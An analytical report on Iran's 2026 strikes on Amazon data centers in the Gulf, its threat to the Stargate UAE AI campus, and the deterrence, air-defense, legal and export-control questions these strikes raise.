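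Aramco restored its oil output within weeks of the 2019 attack, but Amazon's slower recovery does not show that data centers inherently take longer to repair than oil plants. Aramco made its repairs in a country at peace, while Amazon had little reason to install expensive new equipment as long as Iran might strike again. Whatever the reason for the delay, an attacker could expect a few drones to put a cloud region out of action for more than half a year, which raises the value of the damage (*V* in the attacker's rule).

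### Whether Iran meant to hit Amazon

The main evidence of intent is what Iran said afterwards. Its Fars news agency wrote that Iran had deliberately targeted the Bahrain facility "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work, according to Fortune. Just Security's legal analysis, *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*, points out that a drone strike is a strange way to find out what a data center does. heise's *Iran* reported a more straightforward version, that Iran attacked the sites in both countries because they supported enemy operations. The IRGC also claimed responsibility, citing Amazon's support for the US military, according to Haranas.

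These claims may be true, but Iran would have had reason to make them even if the hits were accidental. Heise warned that they could be a justification made up after the strikes. A deliberate attack on an American technology giant would look better to Iran's supporters than a stray drone, and a military purpose would make an attack on a civilian building easier to defend legally.

Fars made its most specific claim about Bahrain, where the physical evidence is weakest. Amazon reported only a nearby strike there. The drone may have narrowly missed the data center, or Iran may have been attacking something else. The physical evidence is much stronger in the UAE, where drones directly hit buildings in two separate zones.

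A rough calculation suggests that the UAE hits were unlikely to be pure chance. By 2 March, 44 drones had come down in the country. If they fell at random over 2,000 km² of built-up land, and Amazon's buildings in each zone covered 0.1 km², the chance of hitting at least two of the three zones would be about 1 in 70,000. These areas are invented, but making each zone three times as large would still leave the chance below 1 in 7,000. However, drones do not fall at random, and an accidental hit would be much more likely if the data centers stood close to ports, bases or other places that Iran was attacking. The calculation is therefore evidence against stray drones, but not against the possibility that Iran aimed at a neighboring site and missed.

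An Emirati spokesman denied that any missile or drone had hit the country directly and blamed all damage on falling debris, according to Samaa TV's *UAE says 161 of 174 Iranian ballistic missiles destroyed*. Amazon's statement that drones "directly struck" two of its facilities contradicts this, as do the Ministry of Defence's own figures for drones that came down in the country. Amazon's account is more credible because the company had inspected the buildings, whereas the government had an interest in reassuring residents and investors. Amazon declined to comment on Iran's reasons for the attack.

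### What is known about military use

Iran's stated reason had some basis. Amazon is one of four companies that won the Pentagon's main cloud contract in 2022. According to news reports cited by Fortune, the US military also used Claude, an Anthropic model hosted on AWS, to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles while attacking Iran.

But none of this shows that the American military was using the three damaged buildings. Pentagon rules require cloud contractors to store the department's data in the United States or on Defense Department premises, unless an official authorises an exception. Just Security found no public evidence of such an exception, or that any other military used the sites. If a military did use them, it more probably ran AI models there than stored files, because a distant data center adds delay to urgent work. Nobody has publicly reported whether the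 attacks interrupted any military computing.

Secrecy makes it hard for a host government to remove this uncertainty. The Pentagon would be reluctant to confirm which sites it does not use, since that would help an enemy work out which ones it does, and Iran might not believe the denial anyway. An American cloud company's data center can therefore become a target because of the company's contracts elsewhere, even if the building serves only banks and shops. The same problem would apply to an AI campus that runs models the Pentagon also uses. Whether believing that a site serves the military would make an attack on it lawful is a separate question, which became more pressing in April, when Iran threatened Stargate UAE.

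American ownership did not protect the data centers. If Iran meant to hit Amazon, American ownership made them a target, and if it meant to hit something nearby, ownership did not make it careful enough to avoid them. The strikes weaken the insurance argument, but they are not a fair test of whether a data center can act as a tripwire, because the United States was already bombing Iran.

### How many drones got through

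The UAE's Ministry of Defence published running totals of the weapons the country faced. Until 10 March, it also reported how many drones came down there. The table uses the ministry's statements in Gulf News, *UAE intercepts 165 ballistic missiles, 541 drones*, Aljundi's *Ministry of Defence* and Aletihad.

| Total since 28 February, up to | Drones detected | Intercepted | Came down in the UAE | Share intercepted |
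|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February | 209 | 195 | 14 | 93.3% |
| 1 March | 541 | 506 | 35 | 93.5% |
| 2 March | 689 | 645 | 44 | 93.6% |
| 10 March | 1,475 | 1,385 | 90 | 93.9% |

The defense did even better against ballistic missiles than against the cheap, slow drones. By 10 March it had detected 262 missiles and destroyed 241 of them. Another 19 fell into the sea, and two landed in the country. Six people had died by then and 122 had been hurt, a small number for an attack of this size.

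These are the defender's own figures, and they do not directly measure damage. A drone that came down in the desert counts as a failure even if it harmed nothing, and one shot down over a city counts as a success even if its debris started a fire. The interception rate was also below average on some days, such as 10 March, when 9 of 35 drones came down in the country and the defense stopped only 74%.

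After that the ministry mostly published how many weapons it had "engaged". By 31 March the totals were 433 ballistic missiles, 19 cruise missiles and 1,977 drones, according to *Iran conflict 2026* (Barton, 2026). By 10 May they had reached 551, 29 and 2,265. These are probably counts of everything the UAE detected, although news reports often describe them as interceptions. On 2 March, for instance, the ministry announced that it had intercepted 148 drones that day, but 148 was the increase in its total for drones detected. Its total for drones intercepted had risen by only 139.

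Whether 2,265 is the number of drones Iran sent or the number the defense shot down makes little difference to the estimate of how many landed. If 6.1% got through, as in the period up to 10 March, about 138 of 2,265 came down in the UAE in the first case, and about 147 of 2,410 in the second. For ballistic missiles, the March rate implies about four landings out of 551, but that rate is based on two events and is not reliable.

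### What this means for deterrence by denial

An interception rate of 94% protects a population very well, but a large, fragile building less well. The next table shows how many weapons get through at different interception rates. Its last column applies those rates to a cloud region with three zones, assuming that ten drones approach each zone, that the defense stops each drone independently of the others, and that a single drone getting through disables a zone. The last assumption is pessimistic, since some drones miss and some hits do little damage.

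| Interception rate | Arrivals out of 100 | Arrivals out of 2,265 | Chance of losing at least two zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 227 | 72% |
| 94% | 6 | 136 | 44% |
| 98% | 2 | 45 | 9% |
| 99% | 1 | 23 | 3% |

Raising the interception rate from 94% to 99% cuts the number of weapons that get through by five-sixths and makes the loss of the region far less likely. Separate zones are therefore still worth having in a war if air defense can keep most of them standing. At a 90% interception rate, separate zones add little because the attacker will probably disable two anyway.

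Denial deters only if the attacker concludes that firing is pointless, and Iran did not conclude this. It fired 689 drones at the UAE in the first three days, or about 230 a day, and then an average of about 44 a day up to the end of March. *Iranian Ballistic Missiles, Cruise Missiles, and Drones* (2026), by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, attributes the early fall to American and Israeli attacks on Iran's forces. Iran may also have been saving weapons for a long war. Ballistic missile attacks on the UAE did not decline noticeably between the third day and 17 March, according to Binnie's *Iran conflict 2026* (2026), and they increased again in the last days of the month.

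The Emirati defense limited the harm but did not persuade Iran to stop. Iran could still make the UAE use up expensive interceptors, frighten foreign residents and occasionally hit something valuable. A weaker defense might have encouraged larger attacks, and nobody can know how many attacks this one prevented. But owners deciding whether to put chips in Abu Dhabi need to know how much damage the drones that get through can do, and two of the first 44 or so apparently disabled most of a cloud region.

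By one reported count, the March strikes affected three of the region's 233 data centers, or 1.3%, which suggests that the risk to the average data center was low. But the count doesn't include how many sites Iran tried to hit. The defense did well if Iran aimed at fifty, but failed alarmingly if it aimed at only three.

A count of sites also gives a small server building the same weight as a giant campus. The planned 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi would add only one site, or at most a handful, to the 233, but it would hold more AI computing capacity than all the UAE's existing data centers together. Amazon lost the use of most of its UAE region after two hits because the region depended on so few sites. The company could absorb the loss, since it planned to invest $220 billion in 2026, mostly in new infrastructure.

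## April 2026: Iran's threat against Stargate UAE

### From 29 sites to 18 companies

Iran gave no warning before it damaged Amazon's data centers. Afterwards it began to announce which technology companies it might attack next, and within five weeks it had named Stargate UAE as a possible target.

Tasnim, an Iranian news agency close to the IRGC, published the first list on 11 March. It covered sites belonging to Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM, Oracle and Palantir, according to Adnkronos' *From Amazon to Microsoft, US Big Tech in Tehran's crosshairs* (2026). Desmarais's *'Enemy technology infrastructure'* (2026) counts about 30 sites. The number was probably 29, spread over Israel, Qatar, the UAE and Bahrain. All Israel News' *Iran names Google, Amazon, Microsoft as targets in widening regional conflict* gives that count, and Small Wars Journal's *Iran's Stargate Threat* (2026) attributes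 the same count to CSIS. The list included offices and research centers as well as data centers, so it threatened less computing capacity than if every site had been a data center.

Tasnim's justification was that the war had expanded to infrastructure. The United States and Israel had helped to expand it. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (Moffet and Travers 2026) reports that their forces bombed at least two data centers in Tehran on 5 March. CSIS reports that on the day Tasnim published its list, a strike hit another data center in Tehran, linked to Bank Sepah, which held salary data for the IRGC.

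The second list, in an IRGC statement of 31 March, named companies instead of buildings. Some reports count 17 companies and others 18, but IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations* names all 18. Seven make chips, computers or network equipment (Nvidia, Intel, Apple, Dell, IBM, HP and Cisco), and five are software or internet companies (Google, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir and Oracle). Boeing, Tesla, GE and JP Morgan are in other industries. The remaining two, G42 and the cybersecurity company Spire Solutions, are based in the UAE, as w.media's *Iran threatens US tech companies* (2026) points out, though many reports call all 18 American. The list omits OpenAI and Amazon, although Iran had already attacked Amazon.

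The IRGC claimed that American technology companies helped to track the Iranian leaders whom the United States and Israel were assassinating. It said it would attack a facility belonging to one of the companies on its list for each further assassination after 8 p.m. Tehran time on 1 April, and told the companies' employees to leave work at once. Trump answered that Iran's leaders "don't have much left to threaten", according to The Nation Thailand's *IRGC threatens US firms in the Middle East* (2026).

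On 2 April Iran claimed to have hit an Oracle data center in Dubai. The city's media office called this fake news, then confirmed a day later that debris from an interception had fallen on the front of an Oracle building, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). The debris slightly damaged the façade, and nothing else on the new list had been damaged so far.

### What the video threatened

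The Stargate video appeared on 3 April. Many reports describe the speaker, Ebrahim Zolfaghari, as an IRGC spokesman. More precisely, according to w.media, he is the spokesman for the Khatam al-Anbiya Central Headquarters, the joint command that directs both the IRGC and the regular army in wartime. A post reproduced by Tom's Hardware also places him there. Some reports call him a lieutenant colonel and others a brigadier general, but his role matters more than his rank because he was speaking for the command that would order the strike.

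Zolfaghari said Iran would destroy Israel's energy and communications infrastructure, along with "all similar companies" in the region that had American shareholders, if the United States were to "proceed with its threats" against Iran's power plants. Some accounts say the condition also covered desalination plants, which Trump had threatened too, but Zolfaghari mentioned only power plants in that sentence.

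He did not mention Stargate UAE in that sentence, but the video then zoomed in on the desert near Abu Dhabi and showed the construction site from above, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden to our sight, though hidden by Google." The campus was missing from Google Maps, apparently for security reasons, according to Ynet. Finding it took little intelligence work, since the builders had publicly announced the project and Epoch AI was following the construction on satellite images.

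The video also showed a photograph of technology executives, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella, according to TechSpot. Microsoft is not a partner in Stargate UAE, but it owns part of G42. The photograph suggests that Iran wanted to frighten people with access to the White House, though Iran has not said so.

| Date | Issued by | Named or shown | Stated trigger |
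|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Tasnim news agency | 29 sites of seven companies | None; the war had widened |
| 31 March | IRGC | 18 companies | Any further assassination in Iran |
| 3 April | Joint military headquarters | Companies with American shareholders; pictures of Stargate UAE | An American attack on power plants |

### The campus as a hostage

Only the third of these threats made the safety of a particular asset, the campus, depend on a single American decision.

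Iran could carry out the threat. A month earlier it had disabled most of an Amazon cloud region, and RUSI thinks it highly likely that Iran hit the data centers in the UAE deliberately. Iran had also shown that it would answer one attack on infrastructure with another. After Israel bombed Iran's South Pars gas field in March, Iranian missiles badly damaged Qatar's gas plant at Ras Laffan.

The site's location made the threat even more believable. Tarre places the campus in the desert south of Abu Dhabi. Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran had already struck, is in the same area. If a missile hit the campus, Iran could claim that it had been aiming at the base, not a commercial site. Dennis Murphy of Georgia Tech, quoted in Small Wars Journal, described commercial data centers as large, rather fragile and without air defenses of their own. In early April, experts were still suggesting that the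 UAE might need to deploy air defenses around its server farms.

Stargate UAE was not yet worth very much when Iran threatened it in April 2026. Its first 200 MW consisted of two unfinished buildings, which would cost about $7.6 billion when finished and full of chips, at Epoch AI's estimate of $37.9 billion per gigawatt. The United States uses about 20 million barrels of oil a day, so a $10 rise in the price of a barrel costs American buyers $200 million a day, or $7.6 billion in 38 days. The war had raised the price by much more than $10. The president had accepted that increase, so he was unlikely to change his plans to protect an unfinished site that probably belonged to an Emirati company.

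Destroying the campus could also have united the Gulf states against Iran. The UAE's economic plans depended on AI, and it might have responded to the loss of its most prominent project by joining the bombing of Iran. But Iran had already launched nearly 2,000 drones and more than 400 ballistic missiles at the UAE without drawing it into the war, so an attack on one more target might not have done so either.

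The threat's most serious weakness was its implied promise that Iran would spare the campus if Washington left Iranian power plants alone. In Schelling's account, a hostage influences its owner only if the owner believes that holding back will keep it safe. Three days earlier, the IRGC had declared four Stargate UAE partners, G42, Oracle, Nvidia and Cisco, to be targets for a different reason. Even if Washington spared the power plants, Iran might attack the campus anyway if Israel killed another Iranian general. The video also made the offer less clear by describing all communications companies in the region as legitimate targets. Each new threat made Iran look more dangerous but reduced what Washington could gain by giving in to any one of them.

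Iran presumably wanted first to protect its electricity supply. It may also have hoped that Abu Dhabi and the technology companies would urge restraint on Trump. The threat could do damage even if it achieved neither aim, because insurers and lenders had to take it seriously. Tarre reports that within days some investors were considering northern Europe, India and Southeast Asia for AI projects instead. Iran could drive investors away without firing anything, but that would not protect its power plants.

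### Whether it restrained Washington

Trump had first threatened the power plants on 21 March, when he gave Iran 48 hours to reopen the Strait of Hormuz. Iran's military answered that it would attack energy and information technology sites across the region. Trump postponed the strikes on 23 March and again a few days later, both times before Iran released pictures of Stargate UAE. The second postponement moved the deadline to the evening of 6 April.

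On 5 April, after the video, Trump extended the deadline by one more day, to 8 p.m. in Washington on 7 April, and threatened to destroy bridges as well as power plants. Iran rejected a 45-day truce proposed by Pakistan and offered its own ten-point plan. Less than two hours before the deadline, when it was already 8 April in Iran, Trump announced a two-week ceasefire. The power plants were still standing, and nobody had confirmed any attack on the campus.

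No public evidence links Iran's threat to the American decision to agree to a ceasefire, though the order of events alone might suggest that the threat worked. Trump gave three reasons for the ceasefire: Pakistan's leaders had asked him to hold off, the United States had met its military objectives, and the two sides were close to a lasting agreement. He made the ceasefire conditional on Iran opening the strait. Iran presented the outcome as a victory and as American acceptance of its plan, and neither government mentioned data centers.

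Officials rarely admit that an enemy has frightened them, so their silence is weak evidence. The rival explanations are a stronger reason for doubt, because each would have led to a ceasefire even if OpenAI had never heard of Abu Dhabi:

- The closure of the strait was making oil expensive for American voters, and Iran was offering to let ships through.
- Trump had been preparing to stop. He told Americans on 1 April, two days before the video, that the war's main objectives were "nearing completion", as w.media reported.
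- Bombing power plants would have cut electricity to hospitals and waterworks, and many lawyers had warned that it could be a war crime.
- Iran could have retaliated against the Gulf's own power and desalination plants, on which millions of people depend for water.
- The ultimatum may have been a bluff, to be extended until Iran offered something.

The fourth explanation comes closest to being a success for Iranian deterrence. Washington may well have feared what Iran would do to the Gulf's infrastructure in general, of which Stargate UAE was a small part. If so, Iran would have had nearly the same influence without the video.

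The ceasefire is weak evidence that the Stargate threat mattered to Trump, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose an observer saw a 20% chance that the threat mattered, and thought a ceasefire was 65% likely if it did and 60% likely if it did not. After the ceasefire, the observer should raise the 20% only to about 21%. Stronger evidence would have to come from a record of what Trump's advisers told him, or from a case in which Iran threatened the campus and nothing else was pushing Washington toward restraint.

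Any effect was also temporary. After the ceasefire broke down in July, Trump threatened Iran's power plants again.

### The test for a lawful target

Iran defended its threats in legal terms, calling the companies legitimate targets. The law of armed conflict classes every object as either a military objective or a civilian object, and attackers may aim only at military objectives. The definition of a military objective comes from a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Iran, Israel and the United States never joined that treaty, but the definition binds them as customary law, according to Just Security's analysis of the Amazon strikes. It applies equally to both sides, regardless of who started the war.

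An object must pass both parts of the test to be a military objective. First, it must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, use or purpose (its intended future use). Second, destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank meets the first part by its nature, and an office block meets it by its use while an army runs its headquarters there. The office block becomes civilian again when the army leaves for good.

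Even when a target passes the test, the rule of proportionality forbids attacking it if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military gain. The attacker must also take feasible precautions, such as checking what the target is, attacking when fewer people are inside, or choosing a weapon that does less damage.

### A cloud site with some military work

Suppose 5% of the servers in a data center process intelligence for the American military and the rest serve banks, shops and a hospital. Most lawyers would accept that the military servers make an effective contribution to military action. On the majority view, their presence makes the whole building a military objective, however small their share. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, published in July 2026, takes the minority position that the rest of a building stays civilian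 if the attacker can identify and hit only the military part. An attacker using a drone can rarely do that when the military part is a row of server racks.

The lawyers disagree more sharply about the other 95%. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts damage to the civilian parts of such a building when weighing proportionality, while the United States and Israel do not. Both views include harm to people inside or nearby, and to patients who would foreseeably die because their hospital lost its systems. Neither includes mere inconvenience, such as a banking app that stops working. Iran could therefore defend an attack on an American cloud site more easily under the American reading than under the ICRC's.

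Backup copies make the second part of the test harder to apply. According to Just Security, destroying one of several copies still offers a definite advantage, but a small one that could justify little civilian harm. Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), by two professors at the US Military Academy, suggests that the same attack might offer too little advantage to pass the test.

Moffet and Travers are stricter than either. They consider the strikes on Amazon likely war crimes, and think an attack on a data center shared by military and civilian users may be indiscriminate, because a bomb cannot separate military data from civilian data. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) finds the case for attacking a site that supports military targeting serious, but finds no public evidence that Amazon's sites did so. The Lebanese digital rights group SMEX would not treat data centers as lawful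 targets at all. That is better read as a proposal than as a description of current law, since no rule exempts a building because it contains servers.

Just Security stresses that a company's contract with the Pentagon is not enough to make a building a lawful target, because the building itself has to serve the military. An attacker in doubt must presume it is civilian. On the public evidence, Iran had not shown that it was entitled to attack Amazon's sites.

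The law also requires defending armies to take feasible steps to keep their work away from civilians. Moffet and Travers conclude that armies should therefore use physically separate data centers, just as a government should not put a munitions factory in a residential district. Companies often separate military data from civilian data only by software, on shared machines. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an enemy can then argue that the hardware itself contributes to military action. It advises companies to publicise the civilian nature of their sites, but concedes that many cannot yet separate military from civilian work.

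### An unfinished campus

Stargate UAE was a much easier case in April. It was a construction site, which is not military by nature, and nobody could have been using it to run military AI. Being in the same desert as an air base does not make it military by location either. The Lieber Institute article limits that category to data centers at places that already have military significance, such as on a base. Purpose was the only remaining ground for treating the site as military.

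Iran's case depends on which of the two readings of "purpose" applies. The reading in Just Security's July article requires evidence reliable enough for a reasonable commander to conclude that the enemy will use the object for military ends, so the mere possibility of conversion is not enough. Iran had no case under this reading, because it had published no evidence of a military plan for the campus.

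The Lieber Institute article goes further and argues that some data centers may qualify as military objectives before any army has used them, if a contract provides for military use or if the machines have capabilities that an army would want. An army might want Nvidia's best chips, and OpenAI does work for the Pentagon. But the article still requires a definite military advantage, and says it is doubtful that one exists if the enemy has plenty of alternatives. The first 200 MW would have been at most about 1% of American AI capacity, so losing it would hardly have slowed an American air campaign, and Iran's case is weak even under this broader reading.

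A finished campus would be harder to classify, because its operators could move work between buildings without outsiders noticing. According to Just Security, when a site consists of separate structures, only those in military use can become military objectives. If the Pentagon rented one hall at a 5 GW campus, Iran could not lawfully treat the whole site as a target, and it might be unable to tell which hall the Pentagon was using.

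Iran's condition undermined its own legal argument. Whether the campus served the American military did not depend on whether Washington bombed a power plant in Iran. By promising to spare the site if the power plants were safe, Iran indicated that its purpose was to apply pressure, and most lawyers do not count pressure on a government as a military advantage. (An arbitration commission for Ethiopia and Eritrea once took a looser view.)

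Iran could not have justified an attack on the campus as a reprisal, which is an otherwise unlawful act meant to make an enemy obey the law. Customary law may allow limited reprisals against civilian property, but only against the state that broke the law first. Just Security applies this rule to Kuwait, whose desalination plants Iran could not lawfully attack in response to American violations. The same reasoning protects an Emirati campus, even one with American shareholders. The law also limited Trump, who could lawfully bomb an Iranian power plant only if that plant qualified as a military objective.

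### Microsoft's call for new rules

Microsoft had data centers in the UAE, Qatar and Israel when the war began and was planning to open more in Saudi Arabia. Its president, Brad Smith, called for strong international rules to protect civilian infrastructure, including data centers, according to Briefly's *Microsoft hints at bit bunkers for war zones*. He also indicated that the attacks would change how the company designs buildings in dangerous regions, which suggests he was not relying on the rules alone. In June, *The world's internet infrastructure is under threat* (Inverarity, 2026) also called for an international legal framework for data centers and seabed cables.

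Civilian data centers already have legal protection. Smith's difficulty is that an attacker cannot easily tell which ones are civilian, and Microsoft is one of the Pentagon's four main cloud contractors. A new treaty would help only if companies and armies separated their work and let someone verify it. The ICRC is developing a digital emblem that would mark the systems of hospitals and aid organisations as protected, much as a red cross marks an ambulance. Hickey and colleagues doubt that it will solve the problem of sites shared by civilian and military users.

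Governments can reduce the danger without a treaty by choosing sites more carefully. *Data Centers at War* (Klonowska and Schmitt, 2026) points out that peacetime decisions about where to put data centers and how to protect them may determine the risks to civilians in a war. By October, when it was written, Russia and Ukraine were also attacking data centers, as *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall, 2026) reported.

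## April to December 2026: a broken ceasefire and closer ties with the UAE

### Secret strikes by the Gulf states

The April ceasefire did not stop the fighting at once. On the morning of 8 April, hours after Trump announced it, aircraft bombed an oil refinery on Lavan, an Iranian island in the Gulf, cutting the refinery's output for months. Nobody claimed the attack, and Israel denied responsibility. Iran did not name the attacker, but it fired missiles and drones at the UAE and Kuwait in response.

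On 11 May The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reported that the UAE had bombed the refinery as part of a series of secret strikes on Iran coordinated with Israel. The UAE has not acknowledged the strikes, though its foreign ministry insisted on the country's right to respond to attacks with force. Days later, American officials told The New York Times that Saudi Arabia had also attacked Iran. The Saudi air force reportedly hit drone and missile launch sites in Iran and Iranian-backed militias in Iraq.

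If these reports are right, Iran's bombardment had secretly drawn both countries into the war, and they were providing some of their own deterrence by punishment. The secrecy probably weakened that deterrence, because punishment deters best when the other side knows who will inflict it. On 14 May Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, accused the UAE of direct involvement in the attacks on his country, but he was less definite about whether Emirati forces had struck Iran themselves, saying that they "may even have acted directly against us". He may have known more than he said. Secrecy also helped both sides, because Iran was under less pressure to retaliate for a raid that nobody had admitted.

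### The July breakdown

The ceasefire collapsed over attacks on shipping. The United States bombed Iran on 7 July after projectiles hit three tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. The next day the IRGC said it had fired on American military sites in Bahrain and Kuwait, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran targets sites in Bahrain, Kuwait after wave of US strikes* (2026). Trump declared the ceasefire "over". By 21 July American forces had bombed Iran on ten nights in a row, with the stated aim of weakening Iran's ability to attack commercial ships, as Nicol-Schwarz and Lim reported in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* (2026).

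By then both sides were also hitting roads, bridges, and water treatment and desalination plants, according to Kartashov's *Иран нанес удар по дата-центру Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026), an article in Russia's government newspaper. Iran's health ministry counted at least 50 dead and 517 wounded in a week of American bombing.

### What happened to Amazon's sites in Bahrain

On 21 July, or late the night before, the IRGC said it had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with several cruise missiles. It called the attack retaliation for an American strike on Darkhovin, a nuclear power plant under construction in southwestern Iran, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Three days later the IRGC claimed to have destroyed Amazon's remaining building in the country, according to RIA Novosti's *В Иране заявили, что уничтожили здание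 дата-центра Amazon в Бахрейне* (2026).

At first nobody else confirmed either claim. Amazon did not comment, and its status page could not be used to check them because the Bahrain region had been offline for months and the last public update was from 30 April. Bahrain confirmed that it had intercepted Iranian attacks but did not confirm what they had targeted or damaged, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian forces claim to strike Amazon data infrastructure sites in Bahrain*.

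About a week later, satellite images confirmed damage at two data centers, in the towns of Zallaq and Askar. Tasnim published detailed pictures of the damage, and Bloomberg then found damage at both sites in images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, according to OODA Loop's *Amazon Data Centers Hit in Iran Strikes, Satellite Images Show*. Each pixel in a Sentinel-2 image is at least 10 meters across on the ground, so the images can show a burned roof but not whether the servers underneath survived. Better images were scarce because Washington had pressed American companies and Europe to restrict satellite pictures of the region, according to Ars Technica's *Iran struck Amazon data centers again amid widening war, satellites show* (2026).

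ACLED recorded strikes on the Askar site on 18 and 21 July and on the Zallaq site on 24 July, according to ICT Business. Batelco, Bahrain's main telecoms operator, runs the Askar building, which houses Amazon equipment. If ACLED's dates are right, Iran hit Askar three days before it announced its retaliation for Darkhovin.

| Question | What Iran claims | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did Iran hit sites that Amazon uses? | Yes | Satellite images show damage at two sites; ACLED recorded three strikes |
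| Did it destroy them? | Yes | None; the independent images are too coarse |
| What did it fire? | Cruise missiles, on 21 July | ACLED mentions only "projectiles" |
| Why? | Darkhovin; later, Amazon's support for the US military | None |

Amazon gave up on data held only in Bahrain in September, but it is unclear from its notice how much harm the July strikes did. The company dated the disruption to March and did not mention July in the passages Haranas quotes. On 30 April it still expected to restore both regions within months, so the July damage could explain why it later gave up on Bahrain. But it also gave up on one zone in the UAE, where nobody has reported a new hit in July, so it may have found the March damage worse than it first thought.

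In either case, the July strikes interrupted little or no service because customers had already lost access to the region. But the strikes may have destroyed equipment and data that Amazon could otherwise have saved.

### Answering one strike on infrastructure with another

In March, Iran had responded to an Israeli attack on its gas field by hitting a similar target, Qatar's gas plant at Ras Laffan. Retaliating against the same kind of target shows the other side which act is being punished, and in Schelling's account coercion depends on that connection.

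Retaliation is easier to recognize when it hits the same kind of target, such as gas facilities for gas facilities. A data center is a less obvious match for a half-built reactor, and there is no clear way to compare the damage. Iran also made its message less clear by giving a second reason for hitting Amazon, that the company works for the US military. If the attack was a reply to the strike on Darkhovin, Washington could protect other data centers by sparing Iranian power plants, but that would not work if Iran hit Amazon for its military work.

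Much of the punishment also fell on people who had not made the decision to bomb Iran. After American aircraft bombed Darkhovin, Iran retaliated against Amazon's equipment in Bahrain, in a building that a Bahraini company runs. Such retaliation can restrain the White House only as far as the White House cares about Bahrain and Amazon.

Exchanges like this tend to grow even when both sides mean to match each other. Suppose each government answers with what it considers equal damage, but judges damage to itself 30% more severe than its opponent does. Each reply is then 1.3 times as large as the strike before it, and the sixth reply is almost five times as large as the first strike (1.3⁶ ≈ 4.8). The 30% figure is hypothetical, but the spread in July from military sites to bridges and drinking water fits this pattern. A simpler possible explanation is that each side was running out of military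 targets it could easily hit.

The exchange over Darkhovin was milder than it sounds, because the plant had never produced electricity and Amazon's region had been offline since the spring. Iran could announce that it had destroyed a famous American company's data hub while causing Washington little new trouble. Iran may have been unable to do more, rather than choosing to hold back.

The American attack on the unfinished Darkhovin power plant in July also tested Iran's April threat against Stargate UAE better than the April ceasefire had. Iran had made the threat in case the United States attacked Iranian power plants, and it evidently did not protect Darkhovin. Iran then hit an American company's data center, but not the Abu Dhabi campus shown in its video. It may have been holding back a strike on the campus in case the United States attacked power plants that supply Iranian homes. It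 may also have doubted that its missiles would get through, or feared another raid like the one on Lavan. The public evidence does not distinguish between these explanations.

### What the July export rule allows

On 10 July, three days after the bombing resumed, the US Commerce Department eased its export controls on the UAE. Its rule in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, allows some buyers in the UAE to import advanced AI chips without a license and sets no limit on the number. Other buyers there still need a license.

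The department sorts countries into groups that determine which license exceptions exporters can use. The rule moved the UAE from groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries of concern over chemical and biological weapons and missile technology, to A:5, which includes close American allies in Europe and Asia. That move alone would have ended chip licensing for almost the whole country, because the department enforces its worldwide license requirement mainly on countries in certain D groups and exempts those in A:5. The rule therefore explicitly keeps the requirement for the UAE and exempts only a list of approved recipients.

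The two separate privileges are importing chips without a license and using an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). STA covers certain military items, satellites and equipment for oil, desalination and nuclear power, subject to paperwork and other conditions.

| Recipient in the UAE | Chips without a license | STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
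| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company Core42 | Yes | No | 6 April 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company | No, but the department intends to review applications favorably | No | – |
| All others, including other state-owned companies | No, unless the department adds them to the list | No, unless added | – |

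The final recipient and every end user of the chips must be on the list. A company can apply to join, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide after consulting the State Department and the national security adviser. Approval does not override the separate bans on certain users and uses.

The change is large for Stargate UAE. G42, the probable owner of the chips, is on the list with OpenAI and Oracle, so until April 2027 they can fill the campus without seeking US approval for each shipment. The department expects the whole rule to eliminate only about 50 license applications a year, but a single license can cover tens of thousands of chips.

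Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42. That is fair for the government, and for G42 until next April, but not for the country as a whole. The article also says that state-backed companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips, but the rule excludes state-owned corporations other than G42 and Core42. The law firm Morgan Lewis is more accurate in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), which concludes that the rule "does not generally ease" exports of advanced chips to the UAE.

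Just Security makes a stronger point about supervision. The US government had used conditions in earlier licenses to limit Chinese customers' remote access to data centers in the UAE. Those conditions no longer apply where no license is required. The general bans remain, but they are less targeted than terms written for one buyer.

The expiry date preserves some American leverage. If G42 and Core42 have not become American companies by 6 April 2027, they will have to apply to stay on the list. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define what becoming an American company means, which leaves Washington room to bargain. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Stargate's chips would then belong to a mostly American-owned company, and it would be harder for Washington to dismiss an attack on them as a partner's loss. American ownership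 would make the campus a better tripwire, but Amazon's experience suggests that it might also make the campus a more attractive target.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) attributes the change to the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its support for American interests, including Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. The rule also cites the UAE's "key role" in that campaign, its efforts to prevent diversion, and its investments in the United States. The UAE also reaffirmed its pledge to match the campus with data centers in the United States.

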